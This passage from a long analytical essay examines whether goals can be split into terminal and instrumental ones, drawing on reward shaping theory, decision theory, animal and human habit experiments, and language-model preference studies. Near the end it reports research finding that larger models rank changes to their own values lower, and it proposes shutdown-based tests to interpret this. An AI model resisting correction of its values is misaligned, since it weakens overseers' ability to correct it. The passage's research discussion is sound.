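He does say in *Value systematization* that he doesn't think motivations divide cleanly into the two categories, and he uses "goals" for the fuzzy area between them. But when a commenter asked where honesty belonged, he said it was a value insofar as people care about it intrinsically, and might also be a strategy insofar as they care about it instrumentally. On that answer, people can care about honesty in both ways, just as someone can run both for enjoyment and for her health, and the distinction between the two ways can still be sharp.

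### Which goals depend on which

In his argument from genes, Ngo claims that we can describe a person's goals without calling any of them terminal, by saying which goals have power over which others and how easily the person could replace each one. He thinks the concept of a terminal goal is mainly useful for describing people who have reshaped their goals to sharpen the distinction between terminal and instrumental ones, which makes the concept a self-fulfilling prophecy.

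One commenter asked him what a distinction between terminal and instrumental goals would be, since he seemed to have just described one. Another asked themselves why they were writing their comment. They wanted to finish it because nobody had explained the point well yet, and after a few more answers they reached something like "because it's intrinsically beautiful". They could replace many of the steps along the way and still want to understand things or find beauty in them. They found the word "terminal" useful for such goals, although they agreed that some activities, such as writing, are both terminal and instrumental.

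A further objection is that instrumental goals, such as wanting penicillin, depend on beliefs. A person who eats spinach only for her health is making a mistake if it isn't healthy, but a person who likes the taste of chocolate doesn't need any such belief. She may have an instrumental reason not to eat chocolate, because it contains so much sugar, but she still likes it. The commenter concluded that instrumental and terminal goals are clearly different, although a set of terminal goals can still be inconsistent.

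Ngo's measures don't capture this difference. A man may hate his job but need the salary. His mortgage, his children's school and his wife's plan to retrain all depend on the job, and he would struggle to find another. By Ngo's measures, keeping the job is about as fixed as a goal can be, yet he would resign if he won the lottery. His fondness for an old song has almost no effect on the rest of his life, and he may be tired of it by next year, but he listens to it for its own sake.

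Ngo could answer that money has power over the job, since the man would give up the job if he had enough money. That is a better description, but if we keep asking what has power over money, we may reach something that nothing else has power over, which would in effect be a terminal goal. To avoid this, Ngo would need a person whose goals all have power over one another.

*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a reply to Ngo's post, proposes to replace the two kinds of goal with degrees of control. In its example, someone who wants caffeine decides to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken, so she has tea instead. Her goal of getting caffeine has to control her goal of getting coffee, or she would insist on walking to a coffee shop. A goal can be more or less closely managed, although the reply suggests that most goals fall near one end of the range or the other.

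A commenter on that post liked the idea because goals could regulate one another without any goal at the top. For example, a woman's ambition might stop her from spending every evening with friends, while her friendships stop her from taking a job abroad. This could well be how she decides things, but it doesn't mean she wants one for the sake of the other. Each goal limits what she does for the other, and she may want both her career and her friends for their own sake.

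Commenters also disagreed about whether people's goals work like separate agents. One who had spent years in computational neuroscience thought a person plans for only one goal at a time, while the other goals compete for attention without making plans. Another described wanting to go to sleep because tomorrow mattered and also wanting to stay up so that tomorrow wouldn't come, and felt the two desires pulled against each other like rival voters. Neither view affects whether some goals are terminal, because a person who plans for one goal at a time can still want several for their own sake.

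### Compromise goals

Ngo separates his description of how goals develop from the question of which goals a person should pursue. He says he has no formal answer to that question. His informal answer is that goals can often gain by cooperating, so people should arrange their lives to make that easier, particularly by developing new compromise goals that keep the most important parts of the old ones.

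For example, a man might want to be outdoors and also want to see more of his teenage daughter, who spends her weekends taking photographs. He could spend Saturdays hiking and Sundays with her. Or he could suggest that they photograph birds together on the coast, and after a year they might both care about the birds.

Elsewhere in the same collection, Ngo says he distrusts people who let one goal take over because he thinks of extreme morality as one part of a person seizing control of the others. When someone objected that extremists often feel no inner conflict, he compared them to a dictator who makes people attend his parades and points to the cheering crowds as proof that his country is united.

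This is attractive advice, but it doesn't depend on the claim that no goal is terminal. A person with several terminal goals has just as much reason to look for ways to achieve them together. The advice also doesn't say which goals the compromise should include. Suppose a man wants to be a good father and also wants to humiliate a former colleague. A compromise that preserved the best parts of both goals would be worse than getting rid of the second. Ngo could say that the grudge conflicts with the man's other goals, but a sincere wish to tell the truth about his employer might conflict with them too.

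One commenter thought that creating a goal always harms the goals a person already has, because they would do better without a rival, even though a new goal can bargain with them once it exists. Ngo replied that it harms them no more than hiring new staff harms a company's existing employees. He assumes that a person can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture.

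The commenter accepted that a new goal could be worth having if there was no other way to get the work done. But people can often work out directly what to do for a goal they already have. A woman who wants to lose weight can look up the calories in her lunch without starting to value arithmetic for its own sake. It is unclear why larger plans would require new goals.

New goals may be useful to people partly because no one can calculate every step of a long plan. Kate can't work out each day how studying anatomy will give her something to live for, and she will probably study better if she comes to care about anatomy. A planner that could keep track of everything would have less need for new goals.

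### Growing first and spending later

Ngo contrasts his view with one he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. According to Ngo, people who take this picture seriously tend to divide the future into a phase in which an agent gathers resources and a later phase in which it spends them on whatever it values. For instance, an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might spend a very long time acquiring galaxies before making any paperclips.

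Ngo admits that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals doesn't strictly imply two phases, but he thinks it would lead to them in many circumstances. He prefers a picture in which agents form their values while they grow. Children begin with vague values, develop these in ways that are useful to them, and end up with richer goals that satisfy the early ones but go far beyond them. He compares this to the evolution of large organisms, which pass on the ancient genes for chlorophyll or ATP but are much stranger and more wonderful than the bacteria that first carried them.

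A commenter replied with the example of a small research nonprofit that grows into a vast corporation and acquires goals richer than its original ones, such as making profits, beating its rivals and paying its executives enormous bonuses. The commenter thought the founders should press a button, if they had one, that would prevent this drift without any downside and have the corporation spend everything it had gained on its original purpose. Ngo's picture might then describe how organisations and people are now, while Bostrom's would describe what they would become if they were more rational.

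The founders' example shows that a goal isn't worth serving just because it grew out of earlier goals. Ngo needs another reason to call a person's later goals an improvement. The comparison with evolution can't provide one, because a parasite also carries ancient genes and that doesn't make it admirable.

But the commenter's conclusion depends on whether the founders consult their original goals or their later ones. Suppose a couple open a restaurant to make money, and after twenty years they care more about their regular customers than about profit. At the beginning they might have pressed a button that would keep them interested only in money. They would probably refuse to press it now, and it isn't obvious that they would be less rational than they were when they opened the restaurant.

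Another commenter pointed to changes in American business that began in the 1970s, when economists argued that managers were running companies for their own comfort. Companies then tried to align managers' interests with shareholders' by paying managers in stock. The commenter thought people could likewise get better over time at making their instrumental values serve their terminal ones, without making any of the instrumental ones permanent. However, the comparison only works if companies should serve shareholders' interests, and the employees of a company that closed an unprofitable factory might well have disagreed with that.

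## Whether behaviour can reveal which goals are terminal

If behaviour showed which goals are terminal, observation could settle much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ngo. The natural test is to stop a goal from leading to whatever it usually leads to, make sure the agent knows this, and see whether the agent still pursues the goal.

Suppose a man buys rye bread at a bakery every morning, until the bakery stops making it. If he stops going, he was probably going for the bread. If he keeps going, the bread wasn't his only reason, but the visits may still be a means to something else, such as talking to the baker. To show that the visits are a terminal goal, a tester would have to remove that result too, along with every other result the man cares about. He may also keep going out of habit, which is a problem for anyone who uses this test in a laboratory.

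Even if he stops, he may have liked the visits for their own sake, just as the runner who switched to a stationary bicycle still loved running.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test that guarantees a consequence instead of removing it. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it too were sure to bring about that outcome. If the man would happily stay in bed if that were sure to get him rye bread, then he goes out to get bread. Wearing down his shoes is a side effect, because a guarantee that they would also wear down if he stayed in bed wouldn't make staying in bed more attractive. This test separates aims from side effects but not terminal goals from instrumental ones, because it also counts every useful step towards an intended outcome as intended.

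### Three goals for one walk

A small numerical example shows when cutting the link can work. A woman can stay at home or walk to a shop. In the shop, she can only pick up some chocolate, which takes one more step. If the shop has run out, she has to walk home.

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, researchers describe a goal by assigning a number, called a reward, to each step. They also use a discount factor, here 0.9, so a reward counts for nine-tenths as much with each step of delay. The sum of the discounted rewards over a whole course of events works like the utility of an outcome.

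| Goal | Entering the shop | Reaching the chocolate | Leaving without chocolate | Total for the walk | Total for a trip to an empty shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

She wants chocolate under goal A and wants to be at the shop under goal B. While the shop has chocolate, she sets out for it in either case, so her behaviour doesn't show which goal she has. When the chocolate runs out, a trip is worth nothing to her under goal A but still worth 1 under goal B, so the test correctly separates the two goals.

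Goal C looks like a mixture, since it rewards her both for entering the shop and for reaching the chocolate. We construct it by giving each place a number called its potential, which is 0.5 for the shop and 0 everywhere else. The reward for each step is goal A's reward, plus 0.9 times the potential of the place she is going to, minus the potential of the place she is leaving. Entering the shop therefore earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and going from there to the chocolate earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The whole walk is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as with goal A.

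If she finds the shop empty and goes home, she loses 0.5 one step after gaining 0.45. Because of the discount, the loss counts as 0.45 when she enters, so the trip is worth 0. Changing the example to let her wait in the shop makes no difference. She would lose 0.05 at every step, and if she waited for ever, those losses would also cancel the 0.45. So with goal C, as with goal A, even the slightest dislike of walking would keep her at home when the shop is empty.

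A more extreme version of C sets the shop's potential at 1. She then gets 0.9 for entering the shop and nothing for the chocolate, but loses 1 if she leaves without it. Because of that loss, she behaves exactly as she would with goal A, even though being rewarded for entering the shop and not for the chocolate looks just like wanting to be at the shop for its own sake. Wanting the shop differs from wanting the chocolate in how she fares when she gets one without the other, not in the step at which the reward arrives.

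### The theorem behind the example

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding rewards of this kind, a method known as potential-based shaping, never changes which behaviour is best. The added reward for going from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and Φ gives the potential of each place. The agent gains a place's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so over a whole course of events everything cancels except the potential of the starting place. That potential is the same whatever the agent does next, so the added rewards raise or lower the value of every option by the same amount.

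They also proved that any other change, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, can make an agent behave worse by the original standard in some environment. In a 2016 lecture on the paper, Klassen illustrates this with an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. With potential-based rewards, it would have lost as much by riding away from the goal as it had gained by riding towards it.

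So no change to the streets, the shop or the stock of chocolate could separate A from C, as long as two conditions hold. First, the discount factor has to stay the same. If the woman became less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, a trip to the empty shop with goal C would be worth 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, and she would go. But that would be a change in her rather than in her surroundings. Second, the potential has to be 0 wherever the story ends. If everything stopped for good when she entered the shop, she would keep the 0.45, so she would also go.

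Despite the theorem, behaviour can sometimes reveal what a person wants for its own sake. Shaping can change how value is divided among the steps of a course of events, but it preserves the ranking of whole courses of events that begin in the same place, which is the same for A and C. For the runner whose run was worth 2, half of it for enjoyment and half for health, the test of whether she wants to run for its own sake is whether she prefers a run that does nothing for her health to no run at all. Shaping can't change that preference, because it is between whole courses of events.

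This barely affects Yudkowsky's position, because his utility function assigns numbers to whole outcomes. But the theorem does count against trying to identify an agent's terminal goals by checking which steps are rewarded. Under goal C, that method would make entering the shop look partly terminal.

### What an observer could learn

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a person's rewards from what she does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much an observer could learn with unlimited data. Usually several sets of rewards fit the data equally well, a point that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also makes.

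An observer learns least by watching a perfect agent in one unchanging environment. He learns only which actions are best, so any rewards that make those actions best will fit what he sees. For example, he can't tell A from B while the shop has chocolate.

An observer learns more if the woman makes mistakes, provided that she makes larger ones less often. With goals A and C, she loses 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 by setting out one step late. With goal B she loses 0.1, so she delays slightly less. The observer could detect the difference if he knew exactly how prone to error she was. But if goal B gave her 0.9 instead of 1 for entering the shop, she would again lose 0.09 by delaying, and her behaviour would match goal A perfectly for as long as the shop had chocolate. To tell whether she wanted to enter the shop or to get the chocolate, he would need to see what she did when the shop had none.

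Chance adds a further ambiguity. Suppose the shop sells only surprise bars, half of them dark chocolate and half milk. A woman who gets a reward of 1 from either kind behaves like a woman who gets 2 from dark and nothing from milk. They would behave differently if the shop started selling only milk chocolate. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who relies on this sort of data can infer almost any rewards for the parts of a new environment that work differently from the old one. Watching a person in a single environment, even for ever, is therefore an unreliable way to identify her terminal goals.

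Enough comparisons between fragments of a course of events do reveal the reward for every possible step. Suppose the woman compares just entering the shop with taking no step at all. In the standard model of noisy choice, she picks the fragment with the higher total reward more often, and the bigger the difference, the more often she picks it. With goal A, entering the shop is worth 0, so she chooses it half the time. With goal C, it is worth 0.45, and at a typical setting for the noise she chooses it about 61% of the time.

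This seems to allow what the theorem ruled out, but only if she values a step without regard to anything that follows. A real person who says she would like to enter the shop may well be thinking of the chocolate. The model assumes she is not. It also assumes that people's choices follow a known pattern, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely do.

Watching her learn wouldn't help either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One gets the extra rewards from shaping, while the other gets only the original rewards but starts out expecting more from each place, by the amount of that place's potential.

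Suppose both learners walk to the shop for the first time, and apart from that difference neither expects any reward. The first gets 0.45 for entering. The second gets nothing, but it expects being in the shop to be worth 0.5, which is worth 0.45 one step earlier. Both therefore change the value they assign to leaving home by the same amount. Wiewiora proved that their changes remain equal for as long as they have the same experiences. If they choose by comparing the actions open to them, as almost all such programs do, they are also as likely as each other to take any given action next. An observer who sees a learner head for the shop therefore can't tell whether it is rewarded for entering or only started with a high estimate of the shop's value.

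### Value with no bottom level

In each of these examples, every step has a definite reward, even if nobody can discover it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that needs no such basic values, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. The theory assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, such as "I go for a swim with friends". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

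Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the theory with the example of a swimmer who might get cramp. If she assigns a desirability of 10 to a swim without cramp and −20 to a swim with cramp, and thinks the chance of cramp is one in ten, the desirability of the swim is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

The −20 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. If she assigns −10 to cramp without drowning and −110 to cramp with drowning, and thinks the chance of drowning is one in ten, the average is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−110) = −20. If she comes to think the chance is one in five, the desirability of cramp falls to −30 and that of the swim to 6.

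Bolker's axioms require every proposition, however detailed, to be implied by a more detailed one, so the theory contains no most detailed propositions. Mathematicians call such a system atomless. Similarly, a surveyor could record the average height of every field, every half of a field and so on, without ever recording the height of a single point.

It follows that every desirability in Jeffrey's theory depends partly on beliefs. This is a problem for anyone who defines a terminal value as one that doesn't depend on beliefs. The theory also has no counterpart to Yudkowsky's list of outcomes with fixed utilities.

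Broome thinks the underlying objection is strong but perhaps not conclusive. People can often distinguish outcomes from the gambles that lead to them well enough to make practical decisions. They might also be able to distinguish them in principle by treating complete possible worlds as outcomes, since a complete world leaves nothing undetermined.

The lack of a bottom level also doesn't make everything a means. Swimming without cramp is one way of swimming, and the swimmer doesn't swim in order to avoid cramp. She can want to swim for its own sake even though she would want it less if cramp were more likely.

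Jeffrey's theory also allows a version of the test at the start of this section. To find out whether a woman wants to run only for her health, we can ask whether she prefers "she runs and stays healthy" to "she doesn't run and stays healthy". If she does, she has some reason to run besides her health. That reason might be that she meets friends on the way, so we would have to hold that fixed too. Because there are no smallest propositions, we can always add something else to hold fixed. The test can rule out any particular explanation of why she runs, but no list of explanations is guaranteed to be complete.

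### Trading beliefs against desires

Jeffrey's theory also makes it harder to separate what a person believes from what she wants. Suppose Ann and Beth are each going to a party that could go well, so-so or badly.

| How the party goes | Ann's probability | Ann's desirability | Beth's probability | Beth's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.25 | 3 | 0.375 | 2 |
| So-so | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
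| Badly | 0.25 | −3 | 0.125 | −6 |

Beth is more optimistic than Ann but dreads a bad party more. For each result, her probability times her desirability is the same as Ann's (0.75 for going well, 0 for so-so and −0.75 for badly). They therefore rank every proposition about the party in the same order. For example, both are indifferent between "it goes so-so" and "it goes either well or badly". Someone who knew only their preferences couldn't tell which of them was more optimistic.

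Beth's probability for a result is Ann's probability multiplied by 1 plus one-sixth of Ann's desirability for it. This works only if Ann rates no result too low. A result she put at −6 would have a probability of 0 for Beth, and anything worse would have a negative probability, which is impossible. If Ann's desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, no trade of this kind, however small, would be possible.

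Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated a theorem about how far preferences determine probabilities and desirabilities. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes cases where the probabilities are unique from cases where trades like this one remain possible. According to a discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, further conditions can make the probabilities unique, such as unlimited desirabilities or separate judgements about which of two things is more likely.

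An experimenter could also tell Ann and Beth apart by convincing them that a fair coin would decide whether the party went well or badly. Ann would be indifferent between this gamble and a so-so party, whereas Beth would prefer the so-so party. Other decision theories rely on such gambles. Broome points out that they may be causally impossible. For example, a coin can't determine tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that people don't have to imagine such gambles.

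This matters for terminal goals because we usually identify an instrumental goal by changing a belief and seeing whether the want changes too. If beliefs and wants aren't separately fixed, an observer may not know which of them changed. But the trade leaves every preference as it was, so it can't turn a wish for chocolate into a wish to be at the shop. If Ann would rather run and be healthy than be healthy without running, so would Beth. Comparisons that hold consequences fixed therefore give the same result for both.

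### Demski's case against utility functions

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against the view that an agent has a utility function that computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. He thinks many people take this view for granted. To care about beauty, such an agent would need to detect it in an arrangement of particles. Demski, who works on AI alignment, prefers to start from what the agent can think about. It can value chocolate or a friend's happiness directly, and has to keep these values consistent with one another, but it never has to evaluate a whole universe. He finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

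His main example is a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. A computer that examined the days one by one could never confirm that the agent never pressed the button, because the agent might still press it on a later day. No computer could therefore calculate the utility of every possible history. But the agent could still act sensibly by estimating how likely it was to press the button eventually. If it thought the chance was 0.8, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, so it would press the button now and get 10.

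Demski says that if delay brought some real benefit, an agent of the kind he favours might put off pressing the button for ever, while always expecting to press it later. It would then behave just like an agent that liked the benefits of delay and didn't care about the button, so even an endless record of its behaviour wouldn't reveal which goal it had.

A reviewer of the post agreed that an agent shouldn't need to know physics to have preferences, but called the case for Jeffrey's theory weak. The theory doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how the agent should revise the propositions' values as it learns. The reviewer also thought a different approach could solve the problem and keep utility functions.

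The reviewer was equally doubtful about the button. Suppose the button gets pressed on the day a randomly chosen computer program stops running, if it ever stops. No computer can calculate the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop, so the agent can't calculate its expectation, just as it can't calculate its utility. Replacing utilities with expectations therefore doesn't always help, though it may help in ordinary cases. Demski later said that, for illustration, he had combined several separate points into one opposing view, including the claim that utilities must be computable.

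Demski's proposal also bears more directly on Yudkowsky's distinction, which rests on a difference in type between the utility of an outcome and the expected utility of an action. Demski points out that Jeffrey's theory has no such difference. "I give my sister penicillin" and "my sister lives" are both propositions, and the desirability of each depends on beliefs.

However, Yudkowsky's argument about the mother who dies for her son doesn't depend on the two types. "Her son is alive" and "she believes that he is alive" are separate propositions in Jeffrey's theory, so we can still ask which of them she cares about. Yudkowsky could no longer call the egoist's mistake a type error, but he could still show that it was a mistake.

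## What experiments show about animals, people and language models

The man in the bakery example stops getting rye bread because the bakery stops making it. Psychologists usually make the result of an action worthless to the animal or person instead, and then see whether the action continues. They call this method outcome devaluation.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to do so to get the food, but perhaps the sight of the lever simply triggers the movement. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments designed to distinguish these possibilities. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and later made the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that they no longer wanted them. Then they gave the rats another chance to press the lever.

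No pellets arrive during this final test, so the rat can't learn during it that pressing now produces something nasty, and has to rely on what it already knows. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the rat will press less only if it knows that pressing leads to the pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. After moderate training, rats do press less, so they had been pressing at least partly as a means to the food.

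In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much more training did not press the lever less after he had put them off the food. If the only test is whether an action continues once its usual result is no longer wanted, pressing the lever looks like a terminal goal. Psychologists call it a habit instead, because they think the lever has come to trigger the movement regardless of its result.

A rat can have this kind of habit without wanting anything. If it wanted to press the lever for the sake of pressing, we would expect it to look for the lever when someone moved it, or to climb over a barrier to reach it. In the test, the lever is already in front of the rat, so the test can't show whether the rat would do either.

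De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that shows the same difference in people. Those who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with weaker habits, even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of people's habit did not affect how much stale popcorn they ate. If those with strong habits had wanted stale popcorn for its own sake, they should have wanted it in the meeting room too.

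### Attempts to produce the same habits in people

For years only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In that experiment, published in 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then devalued one snack by having them eat it until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

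Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six practice trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it was now safe. Students with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer training made no difference. Longer training also made no difference when the threat was a loud noise, or in a task where people had to respond quickly to some pictures and ignore others.

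The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's. In the second, 51 people trained for either one day or three, pressing keys for M&Ms and popcorn. The one-day group made about 2,100 presses during training and the three-day group about 11,400. After eating their fill of one snack, the one-day group slowed their pressing for it by 1.1 presses a second, and the three-day group by 1.65. In a further test under time pressure, participants had 27 chances to press for each snack. On average they pressed about 22 times for the snack they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

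De Wit and colleagues warn that longer training might still have worked. They mention a diary study in which people took between 18 and 254 days to form a new habit, with an average of 66. Other attempts have also failed. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* reports that five times as many practice trials did not strengthen avoidance habits, although all the trials took place in a single session. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes an experiment closer in method to the bakery example. The researchers weakened the link between an action and its result instead of spoiling the result, and three days of training did not produce a detectable habit.

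### People who keep pressing for a reason

Extra training also made no difference in studies by Pool and colleagues, who worked in several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues, who used a brain scanner as Tricomi had. But most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, even those who had trained for only one day. Both teams concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day was enough.

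*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they didn't have to eat it straight away and could save it for later. They might also have pressed because they thought a high score would please the experimenters, or because they were bored. In all these cases, pressing would have been a means to an end.

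Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money to rule out some of these explanations. They trained 107 students for either one day or three, then told them that one of the two results would now cost them money. The length of training again made no difference to how far the students cut back. The researchers then sorted the students by how much they changed their behaviour, into 71 who clearly cut back and 36 who cut back less. If extra training had created habits, the second group should have contained more of the three-day students. Instead, it contained 24 of the 55 one-day students and only 12 of the 52 three-day students.

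The students who kept pressing were also more likely to have misunderstood what had changed. When the team reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies, they similarly found that people who still liked the snack were more likely to keep pressing for it. It is hard to tell, for the same reason, why the man keeps visiting the bakery after the rye bread has gone.

### Two studies that did find habits

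Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran the experiment outside the laboratory with a phone game. Players could land a spaceship on a planet and search for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit cost a little gold. After either three days or ten, the game showed them a message that their warehouse was full, so they would gain nothing from further visits that day.

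In the researchers' statistical model, visits fell by about 88% compared with the day before among people who had played for three days, and by about 77% and 72% in the two groups that had played for ten days. Longer training therefore seems to have made people somewhat less sensitive to the change, although they still gave up most of their visits. However, the researchers' scores for how far each person had adapted averaged nearly the same after short training (0.47) and long training (0.45), which weakens this evidence.

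Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, looked for habits that last only a moment. Participants practiced using keys to move an orange figure through a maze for either 200 or 600 trials. Then they learned to move a blue figure, for which two of the keys were swapped. In the final test, the two figures appeared in random order, and participants who pressed a wrong key had time to press another.

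People with more practice were more strongly drawn to the orange figure's keys in roughly the first second and a half. By two or three seconds, the difference between the groups had largely disappeared because people had corrected themselves. A woman who presses the old key and immediately presses the new one evidently pressed the old key out of a habit that was no longer useful, not because she wanted to press it for its own sake.

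### Allport's sailor

Long before these experiments, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but don't continue to depend on them. He compared them to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets its nourishment from it. He was disagreeing with Freud and William McDougall, who had traced adult interests back to a few instincts that everyone shares. McDougall, for example, thought that collectors of ornaments and elderly philanthropists both drew their enthusiasm from the parental instinct.

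Allport gives examples in which "what was a means to an end has become an end in itself." One is a man who went to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a rich banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

He also cites experiments. People who are interrupted in a task tend to go back to it, even when someone tries to stop them. Factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up their pace after the bonus ended. Rats that had learned a task because they were hungry often kept performing it when full. In another study, a researcher irritated rats' ears with a sticky liquid, and a month later the rats were still cleaning them unusually often, although the irritation had gone.

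The rats with the sticky ears had probably acquired a habit, and nothing suggests that they wanted to clean their ears. The factory workers may have kept up their pace out of habit, or because they were afraid the manager would notice if they slowed down. The sailor is a more convincing example of a goal because he longs for the sea while sitting in a bank, where nothing would trigger a sailor's habits. He might also spend his savings on a boat, which is the sort of thing people do for a goal.

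However, the sailor is an illustration, not a case Allport studied. Even if we accept the story, it shows only that the man no longer wants the sea for the wages. He might now want it because it gets him away from the office. His motive would then be independent of its origin, as Allport claims, but still instrumental.

McDougall raised a different objection. If means can turn into motives of their own, the skills people practise most should motivate them most, yet adults don't feel driven to walk or get dressed for its own sake. Allport changed his theory in response, arguing that people want to use a skill for its own sake only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to walk does it for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but once they can do these things without thinking, they do them only to get somewhere. He thought art, science and love can keep people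 motivated for life because nobody ever fully masters them.

This answer is ingenious, but it undermines some of Allport's own evidence. A rat that has thoroughly learned its task has mastered it, so under the revised theory the task should no longer motivate the rat for its own sake. Allport also admits in a footnote that some people like walking or talking for its own sake long after learning how.

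### What language models rank as means

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes, though they can't starve it or spoil its food as they can with an animal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and repeated the question with the order reversed.

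The researchers estimated a utility function for each model from these choices. They gave every outcome an average utility and a variance, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model picks one outcome over another depends on the difference between their averages, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. For instance, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. These functions fitted larger models better. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes sampled.

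To test whether models value some states as means, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. For example, the final states might be passing and failing an exam, with a 70% chance of passing for students who study and a 20% chance for those who don't. A model that assigns passing a utility of 10 and failing 0, and values studying only because of the exam, should assign studying 7 and not studying 2.

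For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues found the values of the two final states that best explained a model's utilities for all four states, and measured the remaining error. The error was much smaller for larger models, but it stayed high when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. This suggests that the models' rankings reflect how likely one state realistically is to lead to another.

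But it doesn't show that the models value the starting states only as means. The 7 for studying comes from the researchers' estimate that studying works 70% of the time. If a model's answers reflected a chance of only 50%, then 5 of the 7 would come from the exam, and the other 2 might be value the model places on studying for its own sake. A more direct test would hold the result fixed, by asking whether the model prefers failing after studying to failing without studying.

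### Do models mind having their values changed?

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rank changes to their own preferences. When a model preferred one outcome to another, they had it rank a future in which that preference was reversed. Larger models tended to rank such a future lower the more strongly they held the original preference. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist being changed.

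It also doesn't show why the larger models rank these changes low. Suppose a model strongly prefers that a forest survives. It might rank losing that preference low because it would then do less to protect the forest. In that case, keeping the preference is a means to saving the forest. Or it might rank any large change to its preferences low, whatever happened to the forest. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by describing a future in which the model's preference changes just before its operators shut it down for good. Only a model that counts the change itself as bad would still have a reason to rank that future low.

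*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the basic method with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. But it also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. In the original study, too, even the largest models picked their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

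Models' answers also depend on how researchers ask. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models' answers to questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should be willing to pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' estimates departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These estimates were about what a person wants, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika's results, but they show that a model can answer one kind of question consistently and another inconsistently.

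### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

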